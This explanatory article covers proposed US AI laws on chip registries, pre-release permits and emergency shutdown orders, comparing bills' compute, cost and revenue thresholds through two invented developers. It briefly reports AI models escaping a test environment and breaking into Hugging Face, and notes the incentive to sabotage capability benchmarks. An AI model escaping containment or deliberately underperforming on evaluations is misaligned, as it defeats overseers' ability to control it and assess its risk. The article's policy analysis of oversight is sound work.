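# Chip registration, safety-tested permits and emergency shutdown powers in proposed AI law

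## The three powers and the bills that propose them

Since 2024, legislators and advocacy groups in the United States have drafted several laws that would give government new powers over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Three powers recur in these drafts. A chip registry would record who holds the processors that train large AI models. A permit rule would ban the release of such a model until officials had reviewed its safety tests. An emergency order would require a company to slow, restrict or stop a system immediately. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

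Suppose a company orders 20,000 AI chips for a new data centre in Texas. Under a chip registry, a federal agency would learn the buyer's name, the number of chips and the address, and would also learn if the company later sold half of them. If the company trained a model on those chips and wanted to sell access to it, it would first have to give the agency test results under a permit rule, for instance on whether the model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The agency could refuse a permit until the safeguards improved. If the model started breaking into hospital networks three months after release, an official could use emergency powers to order the company to cut off access that same day.

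### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind large AI models. Manufacturers sell these chips mainly to data centres, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market. A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the computer runs text or other data through the model, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this process on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means passing a question through the fixed weights to get an answer. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took and often needs only a handful of chips.

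Several bills measure the size of a training effort by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training data),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data would therefore take about 10^26 FLOP, a figure that several of the bills described below use as a threshold. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. A project of that size fills a building and draws a great deal of electricity, which is why the authors of these proposals look to chips as something a government can count.

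Weights are much harder to count because they are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, while others publish open-weight models for anyone to download. A developer can shut down its own servers but cannot disable copies on other people's machines.

Developers can rent chips by the hour from cloud providers, so a registry of purchases alone would list the cloud company but not its customers. Some proposals would therefore also require chip sellers and cloud companies to check their customers' identities, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules.

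In pre-release testing, a developer or an outside evaluator checks what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold before users get it. Much of this is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. A useful test also needs a comparison, since a model that repeats information available in any library adds little danger. One 2024 Senate bill therefore directed officials to set a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without the model.

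### Why the proposals combine them

The argument for combining the three powers is that each is weak without the others. An agency that issues permits but keeps no chip records depends on developers to apply, and it might not learn about a firm that didn't until someone reported it. An agency with chip records but no permit power could see a company acquire enough chips to train a dangerous model, yet have no legal basis for objecting to its release. Emergency orders are meant for problems that testing misses. For example, a model may behave well in tests but badly six months later, once customers have connected it to bank accounts or power-grid software. These orders depend on the chip registry, because an official who wants to stop a model needs to know which data centres could be running it.

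Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, argued in the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk from frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time). He said frontier AI must therefore be monitored and regulated under federal law, and that government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency".

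One gap in this scheme is that chip records show who could train a dangerous model but not who is doing so, because 20,000 chips that answer customers' questions look the same in the records as 20,000 chips that train a new model. The powers can also be adopted separately, and some people who favour regulation want only part of the package. Giella (2026) reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, favours mandatory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, arguing that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off. Congress has mostly taken up the powers one at a time.

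### From model law to House bill, 2024–2026

The fullest design came from outside government. On 11 March 2024 the Center for AI Policy published its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) as model legislation, a complete draft law for legislators to adopt or adapt. It would have created a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to handle permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. It also included civil and criminal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The group linked its draft to the 284-page Action Plan that Gladstone AI, a consultancy, had prepared for the US State Department. The draft corresponded to the plan's "Line of Effort 4", on putting safeguards into law, though the group did not endorse every suggestion in the plan. In April the group promoted the draft on Capitol Hill. It had no congressional sponsor at that point, according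 to a Politico Pro report quoted in a LessWrong forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

California came closer to enacting a law that year. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol and to maintain the technical ability to shut down models under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. The bill did not require permits. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He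 warned that the bill could create a false sense of security.

State legislators then turned to disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that developers write, publish and carry out. It cites California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples.

The first bill in Congress to combine chip oversight with a power to stop a release was S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Mitt Romney, an outgoing Republican senator from Utah, introduced it with two Democrats, an independent and another Republican on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers but not their American ones, and owners of very large data centres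 would have had to report the centres' locations. Developers would have had to test each frontier model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department, which could then have forbidden release. Strictly speaking, this was a veto rather than a permit, since the office could choose whether to open a review at all. The bill gave officials no power to order a shutdown after a lawful release. The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems. The bill lapsed with the session, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct.

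On 29 April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a second model law, the Responsible AI Act, which kept all three powers but narrowed them. It exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. A private auditor would confirm a company's safeguards, and a federal office would review the audit before issuing a permit. Data centres would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were. The emergency provisions now included compensation for innocent parties hurt by a shutdown order. The group again invited congressional offices to use its *Model Legislation* (2025) in whole or in part.

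The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers may give federal agencies access to a frontier model for 30 days before wider release. The order does not require companies to obtain clearance. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, and the White House shortened the window to meet industry concerns, according to lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore whom Slaughter and May interviewed for *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department restricted access to two models from the developer Anthropic under export-control law, which Congress had not written for AI emergencies.

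The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) proposes the emergency power most directly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working shutdown capability and to report serious incidents, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to restrict or stop a system after such an incident. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The breach certainly helped the bill, but the printed text is date-stamped 13 July, so Lieu had a draft before OpenAI's disclosure.

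The breach also bears on when a permit should be required. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that it began in an internal evaluation and that one of the models involved was still unreleased, so a permit that applies only at release would have come too late.

| Proposal | Chip registry | Safety-tested permit | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
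| Responsible Advanced AI Act (model law, 2024) | Hardware monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | No; identity checks on large computing customers | No; developer's own safety protocol | No; developer must keep a shutdown capability |
| S. 5616 (Senate, December 2024, lapsed) | Partial: identity checks on foreign customers, data-centre reports | Partial: officials may forbid release after review | No |
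| Responsible AI Act (model law, 2025) | Hardware monitoring, customer checks at data centres | Yes, after an independent audit | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July 2026, pending) | No | No | Yes |

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. He gained some leverage on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Prospects look worse in the Senate, which in September blocked Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a bill with a similar duty to install a shutdown mechanism, Giella noted. If H.R. 9917 does not pass by 3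 January, it expires, as S. 5616 did, and Lieu will have to introduce it again.

Chip controls have much better odds this month. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This resembles a registry, but its purpose is to keep chips out of China, and the company in Texas with its 20,000 chips would have nothing to file. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November also targets exports. It requires licences for chips bound for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of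 computing power to Chinese-owned companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

In late October, reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset and who had worked for a Singapore firm accused of passing restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal fed a bipartisan push for tighter export rules. Because much of the momentum came from this scandal, support for tracking exported chips is weak evidence of support for registering American buyers.

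The midterm elections of 3 November changed who will write the next round of bills. Democrats won both chambers. As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democratic seats to 173 Republican in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. A new House caucus on AI safety, with Moran as one of its three chairs, has more than two dozen members from both parties.

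The most likely starting point for a broad law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing their own duties in those areas. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 4 December 2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and, for some lawmakers, a kill switch. The list does not include permits. AP found no clear consensus on which of these proposals could reach a final bill.

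President Trump is the larger obstacle. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and he favours self-policing by the industry, as in September's voluntary accord with six technology companies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Democrats will be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. They will also be four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to get past a filibuster, so a bill creating any of the three powers will need Republican votes to reach his desk.

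## Which developers, models and chips are covered

A law that creates any of these powers must define who has to obey it. Drafters have used four measures: the number of operations in a training run, the cost of those operations, the developer's revenue, and the model's performance in tests of dangerous capabilities. These measures differ most in when they can be applied. A developer can estimate operations and cost before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run. Capabilities can be tested only during or after training. Revenue is known last, after customers have been paying for the model for months.

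*What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, describes compute as the most common measure in law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends it as one of the best options available now for identifying models that may be high-risk and deserve a closer look. Compute is still a rough proxy. Cravath (2026) explains that training on images and audio as well as text can take more operations than training on text alone, and that a change of architecture or method can raise or lower the total considerably. Two models trained with the same number of operations may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

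### Two invented developers

Two invented companies make the differences easier to see. Both use chips that deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice. Developer A runs 50,000 of them for 90 days. Developer B runs 1,000 for 30 days. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the totals are

A: 50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

B: 1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

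A uses 108 million chip-hours and B uses 720,000. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, A's computing costs $216 million and B's costs $1.4 million. Even at $5 per chip-hour, B's would cost only $3.6 million.

### Where each text draws the line

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, using compute only as a starting point. *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the draft's definitions. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 FLOP was initially low-concern and carried no duties. A system at or above that threshold was medium-concern unless it met the criteria for a higher tier. The high-concern tier had no compute threshold and covered any system with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, as well as any system at or very near the frontier. The draft also named an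 "extremely high-concern" class but left its definition to the new agency, which would have had 12 months from enactment to define it and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment.

Developer B's training run cost little more than a million dollars and falls in the medium tier. B would need no permit, but before training it would have to register who was training the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute to be used. It would then have to test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, B would have to stop training and report, because the model would now be high-concern. B could avoid all of this by ending its run two days early, at 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the 10^24 threshold. thezvi, who supports regulating frontier AI, thought this threshold was too low. It lets the agency watch models that might improve faster than their developers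 expect, but it also requires companies with very small budgets to test their models every month.

Developer A's compute exceeds 10^24 by a factor of about 150, but that alone does not determine whether it needs a permit. In early 2025, a model of that size would have been near the frontier and therefore in the high tier. By late 2026, officials might have to rely on its test results instead.

The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version switched to a spending threshold, exempting developers that spend less than $1 billion. It also exempted developers that build narrow AI with limited applications. B falls far below the spending threshold. A probably does too, since its single run would cost $1 billion only if chips rented for more than $9.26 an hour, though other training runs could push it over. The group's threshold had risen from roughly $1 million to $1 billion in about a year.

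California's SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of more than $100 million. New York's RAISE Act began with the same two thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost threshold and adopted California's newer language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. SB 53, the source of that language, keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

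S. 5616, the Romney bill in the U.S. Congress, applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. A would be covered. B would not, even if it built a specialised biology model, because the compute threshold applied to specialised models as well. The bill therefore excluded specialised models below the threshold, an omission Newsom had complained about in SB 1047.

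S. 5616 defined "developer" very broadly, to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular use. If A published its weights, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting them would be a covered developer, with the same testing duties as A before it could release the result.

The bill set a separate threshold for data centres. A data centre had to report if its linked machines had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s at a peak speed of 10^15 each. A's 50,000 chips come to half of that, so the owner of the data centre would have nothing to report, though A would still have to submit its model's test results. However, the definition does not specify a numerical precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so counting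 8-bit operations would put A's data centre almost exactly at the threshold. For individual chips, the bill used the categories in export-control law.

The Kill Switch Act, as Lieu filed it in the U.S. Congress, sets its computing threshold in dollars instead of FLOP. It covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. A meets this test at any price above $0.93 a chip-hour ($100 million divided by 108 million chip-hours), and B only above $139. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

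Whether the bill covers A therefore depends on its sales. If A releases its model in March 2027 and earns $700 million from it by December, its duties begin in January 2028, but if it earns $450 million from the same model, it has no duties in 2028. The revenue test exempts young companies and academic projects. It also exempts a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers from the bill's emergency orders. The gap is smaller for established companies, because once a company qualifies through one product, the duty to keep a shutdown capability appears to extend to its other systems above the cost threshold, including unreleased ones.

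The test can also cover companies that never trained a large model, because it includes those that operate a system incorporating one. A software company with $500 million in sales from a product built on A's model could qualify even if it doesn't have the model's weights.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases coverage on a combination of compute, spending and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor only if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A higher tier starts above $5 billion in revenue and at $10 billion in spending. Development spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, so A could reach the $1 billion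 threshold sooner than its $216 million training run suggests.

| Text | Main test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model law, 2024 | 10^24 FLOP, then capability | At least medium-concern; permit if dangerous or near the frontier | Medium-concern |
| Model law, 2025 | $1 billion spent on training | Exempt on this run alone | Exempt |
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute | Covered if chips cost more than $0.93 an hour | Not covered |
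| S. 5616 | Over 10^26 operations, type of model, US users | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; strictest rules from $500 million revenue | Covered; strictest rules depend on revenue | Not covered |
| Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of compute and at least $500 million revenue | Depends on last year's revenue | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations, then spending and revenue | Frontier model; main duties depend on spending and revenue | Not covered |

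### How the lines go out of date

The Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to exceed it. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

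Bigger machines explain much of this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer grew 1.9 times a year and its power demand doubled each year, while performance per watt rose 1.34 times. Together, the growth in power and efficiency made the top machine roughly two and a half times as fast each year. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with $7 billion of hardware. If the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will need 2 million chips. Even if those chips were no faster than A's, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours, compared with 58 days for A.

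A projection of 200 models implies fewer than 200 regulated companies, because large developers release several models a year and the spending and revenue tests in newer texts exclude many of the other developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also uses a 10^26 compute threshold in its proposed framework, which it says covers only a handful of well-resourced developers. On Epoch's projection, a compute threshold alone will not keep the group that small for long.

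Dollar thresholds shift in the opposite direction. If speed grows 2.5 times a year and cost 1.9 times, each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. A's $216 million run would then cost about $98 million after three years, and an identical model would no longer meet a $100 million test. Rental prices may not follow hardware costs this closely, because a chip shortage can raise them. SB 1047 used prices at the start of training, so a finished model could not lose coverage when prices later fell. The Kill Switch Act refers only to the prevailing price. If officials took that to mean the current price, an existing model could lose coverage simply because chips became cheaper.

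More efficient training weakens both compute and cost thresholds. If engineers could train a model as capable as A with half the operations, the run would take 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below every 10^26 threshold in the table, though the model would be as dangerous as A.

Developers can reduce their own training compute further through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. B might pay for many of A's answers and train its own model to reproduce them. That model would gain part of A's capability, while its own training stayed near 10^24 FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the stronger model's compute too, because narrow counting lets developers game the threshold. It also notes that regulators have no standard method for deciding which activities count, and that one of the only two open sets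 of guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

New York tried to close this gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the RAISE Act originally covered smaller models derived from large ones, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause along with the cost test. The FRONTIER Act addresses only part of the problem. Its compute count would include A's original training if B fine-tuned A's published weights, but the bill's definition would not add A's compute to B's if B trained a new model on A's answers.

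The training total excludes the computing a model does when it is used. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token it produces, so a model with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^15 operations on a 1,000-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Extra reasoning often improves results on hard problems, which is why Maldonado argues that training compute is a poor measure of newer reasoning models.

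Capability tests avoid these accounting problems but also become outdated. A score of 80% on a fixed benchmark means less once ordinary models reach it, so someone has to keep updating the list of benchmarks. Developers also have a reason to make their models score badly when a high score brings more scrutiny. The 2024 model law would make it a misdemeanor to sabotage a benchmark score, and thezvi thought it should be a felony.

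### Who may change the numbers

Under S. 5616, the Commerce Department would have recommended changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but only Congress could have adopted them, by passing a new law. If the fastest machine becomes two and a half times as fast each year, it could become about six times as fast between recommendations, before Congress begins to debate a change.

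State legislators have also been reluctant to let regulators change the thresholds. *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, from the legal research institute LawAI, noted that the final draft of SB 1047 had almost no provision for updating, and warned that such provisions tend to disappear from AI bills unless someone champions them. Before passing SB 53, California legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust a key definition by regulation, leaving a yearly reassessment. The European Union's AI Act gives the executive more discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can change that figure, and a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

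Of the three federal bills, the Kill Switch Act would give an agency the most freedom to decide what is covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the $100 million and $500 million figures could change within three months. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national security, what the systems can do and how developers share their weights, but could also consider any other factor that seems relevant. The bill doesn't limit how far the figures can be raised or lowered, so a later Secretary could add companies and systems that the original definitions exclude or drop ones they include.

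The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official must take account of better algorithms and hardware, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they allow smaller training runs to produce dangerous capabilities. The 2024 model law leaned toward stricter thresholds. Its administrator would have had to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. thezvi objected that the administrator should also check whether each threshold was still necessary.

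These opposite rules come from a disagreement about what a threshold is for. If the purpose is to watch the newest and least understood models, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. LawAI expects that officials will eventually have enough experience with today's models to lift the duties on them. If the purpose is to catch models that can help someone make a nerve agent, an old model remains dangerous even when better ones exist, and the threshold should fall as such models take less computation to train. It could still rise if defences improved, or if the same help became so widely available that one more model made little difference. Either change requires evidence about capabilities, which a count of operations cannot provide.

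Maldonado would have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. An agency can update a definition faster than Congress can, and can close a loophole once developers start to use it. But it can also write rules that favour established companies, or change the definition to punish a developer the administration dislikes. thezvi supports letting an agency reset thresholds periodically because fixed technical rules are easy to game, but wanted the 2024 draft to give the agency more guidance because discretion invites favouritism. Courts may also object if Congress delegates the choice without a clear standard. The FRONTIER Act provides a standard by telling officials to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. Officials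 would need the power to both widen and narrow coverage to apply that standard faithfully.

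## Registering the buyers of advanced chips

Most of the thresholds above depend on figures that developers report about themselves. Officials could check those figures against a chip registry, which would show who has enough hardware to train a large model and where that hardware is. A legislature creating a registry has to decide which chips to include, who reports them, what the record contains and who may read it. It also needs rules for chips that change owners, break or go missing.

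The drafts cover these questions in varying detail. In thezvi's clause-by-clause reading, the 2024 model law's section on hardware monitoring amounts to tracking "high performance" AI hardware, and he asks what would count. The same law's permit section covers hardware in more detail. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version concentrates on data-centre security and customer checks. S. 5616, the Romney bill, has the most specific list of facts to collect, though it would have left most of them in private files.

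### Which chips count

A registry could cover every chip above a certain price or above a certain speed. Price is easy to read off an invoice, but sellers discount large orders and bundle chips into servers. Second-hand prices also fall even though the chips still work as well as before.

The export-control categories in S. 5616, as its sponsors filed it in the U.S. Congress, were classes 3A090 and 3A001 for integrated circuits and classes 4A090 and 4A003 for computers. The Commerce Department wrote class 3A090 for AI chips and bases it mainly on a figure called total processing performance:

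total processing performance = (trillions of operations a second) × (bits per operation).

An H100 scores roughly 15,800 whether the formula uses its speed in 16-bit operations (about 990 trillion a second) or 8-bit operations (about 1,980 trillion), so the formula avoids the ambiguity about numerical precision in the bill's data-centre threshold. Under Commerce's October 2023 rules, a score of 4,800 puts a chip in the class's top category. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300, so a registry that used the 4,800 threshold alone would cover some home computers.

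Class 3A001 is a poor fit for this purpose. It is an older category that also includes radiation-hardened chips for satellites and very fast signal converters, so S. 5616 would have made the sellers of those parts check their foreign customers too.

### From first sale to scrap

Chip makers are the easiest to supervise because there are few of them, but their records cover only their own sales. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, which then sell to distributors or data-centre owners. The final owner knows where the chips are but has the strongest motive to hide a forbidden use. A registry works best if both the buyer and the seller report every sale, so an official can match the two reports.

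S. 5616 put the main duty on sellers and cloud providers. Commerce would have had a year to write standards for their dealings with foreign customers. At a minimum, a seller would have had to collect the customer's name, its internet address where relevant, the place where it would use the product, and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The bill did not require sellers to record the number of chips or their serial numbers, although officials could have added both.

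The seller would also have kept this information itself. It would have reported to Commerce on whether it was following the standards, and on customers or transactions that might threaten national security. Officials would have had no central file to search for everyone with more than 10,000 chips. The bill's data-centre reports would have gone to the government, but they needed to include only a site's location and its owner's name.

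The bill's exemption for American customers covered any company organised under US law, whoever owned it. A foreign group could have set up a company in Delaware and bought chips through it, and the seller would have had no duty to ask who owned it.

According to thezvi, the 2024 model law would require hardware holders to get a separate hardware permit for work on high-concern systems. Each permit would cover one specific collection of machines, and the holder would have to apply again before substantially changing or adding to it. Officials would score each application on its plan for checking customers' identities, the cybersecurity of the systems and the protection against physical theft. This is closer to a registry of owners than anything in S. 5616, but it would cover only hardware that falls under the law's tiers of concern.

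Suppose the Texas company with 20,000 chips sells 10,000 of them to a firm in Ohio, and 200 of the rest fail over the next year. Under S. 5616, the company might count as a seller, but it would not have to check anything because the buyer is American. The bill had no rules on lost or scrapped chips. In a full registry, both companies would report the sale by serial number. The Texas company would also need evidence of the 200 failures, because an owner could secretly sell a chip and report it as broken. The owner could show a certificate of destruction, or the maker could confirm that the chips were returned under warranty.

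Sellers' and buyers' reports will eventually disagree. If a reseller reports sending 20,000 chips to Texas and the buyer reports receiving 19,000, the most likely explanation is a late shipment or a clerical error. An official would ask for the missing serial numbers, then for shipping papers, and would visit the site if the discrepancy remained. At $40,000 each, the 1,000 missing chips would be worth $40 million. S. 5616 allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules, so the maximum fine would reach that amount after 40 days. The 2024 model law set much harsher penalties for lying to the permit office. According to thezvi, felonies carried prison terms of 10 to 25 years and included knowingly false statements on an application.

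The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked the Commerce Department to add a chip registry to its plan to collect reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. It then wanted the department to require more direct verification in stages, including mechanisms on the chips that confirm their location and use, so that officials could compare the readings with companies' reports. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting plan in January 2025.

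S. 5616 did not specify which officials could read the data. It required the new office to write procedures for protecting proprietary information, and required sellers to protect their customers' privacy. The office also had to coordinate with agencies including the National Security Agency and Commerce's export-control bureau, but the bill did not specify what those agencies could see. Constitutional and privacy law would further limit access and inspections.

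### Who rents the chips

Even a perfect record of who owns the chips would not show who is using them. A cloud company with 100,000 chips might serve thousands of small customers in January and rent most of the chips to one developer in March, and its registry entry would stay the same because no chips were bought or sold.

Customer checks at cloud companies are the usual remedy. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that they give regulators more precise control than limits on chip purchases, because a provider can cap a customer's computing use and suspend access at any time. A chip seller can do neither once the chip has shipped. The paper proposes that government and industry agree on a threshold for these checks and update it as the technology changes, so that ordinary customers don't face the paperwork.

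California's SB 1047 had the most demanding version. It covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same figure that S. 5616 later used for data centres. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, supply them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. These duties would have applied to both American and foreign customers. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the state laws that followed did not revive them. CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered computing providers and auditors.

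The Commerce Department had proposed a narrower rule in January 2024 that would require American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later.

Commerce's interim rule of November 2026 requires export licences for data centres abroad that rent to Chinese companies or to customers headquartered in some other countries. An operator can need a licence even for chips it already has, including those that left the United States years ago, if it starts using them for such a customer (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). To comply, an operator has to know where each large customer has its headquarters. The Remote Access Security Act,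 which the House has passed, would go further and let Commerce require licences for remote access itself when the department finds a serious risk.

All of these checks depend on what customers tell their providers. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and a training run looks different from many small jobs, but the company usually cannot see what the model is for. A customer can also rent from five providers at once and stay below each one's threshold, and no provider would notice unless someone pooled the records. Neither S. 5616 nor SB 1047 provided for routine pooling. Under the 2024 model law, a developer registering its training plan would have had to name the cloud services it used.

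### Tracking chips abroad: the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, is the closest thing to a registry that Congress might pass this month. Eastland reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, summarised its aim at a hearing by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

The bill uses export classes 3A090 and 4A090 and only the AI-related parts of the two older classes, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. That avoids the overreach in S. 5616. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft excludes consumer hardware and targets the processors that data centres use for AI.

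Exporters would have to fit each covered chip or system with a "chip security mechanism" and notify Commerce if they learned that a product had been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which would count even periodic on-site audits or inventories as mechanisms. Other options are company attestations and location signals from the chip. Commerce would choose among these options and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

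That choice matters a great deal because a smuggler will readily sign a false attestation. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly argues that audits also need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that can predict an inspection can remove anything incriminating before the inspector arrives.

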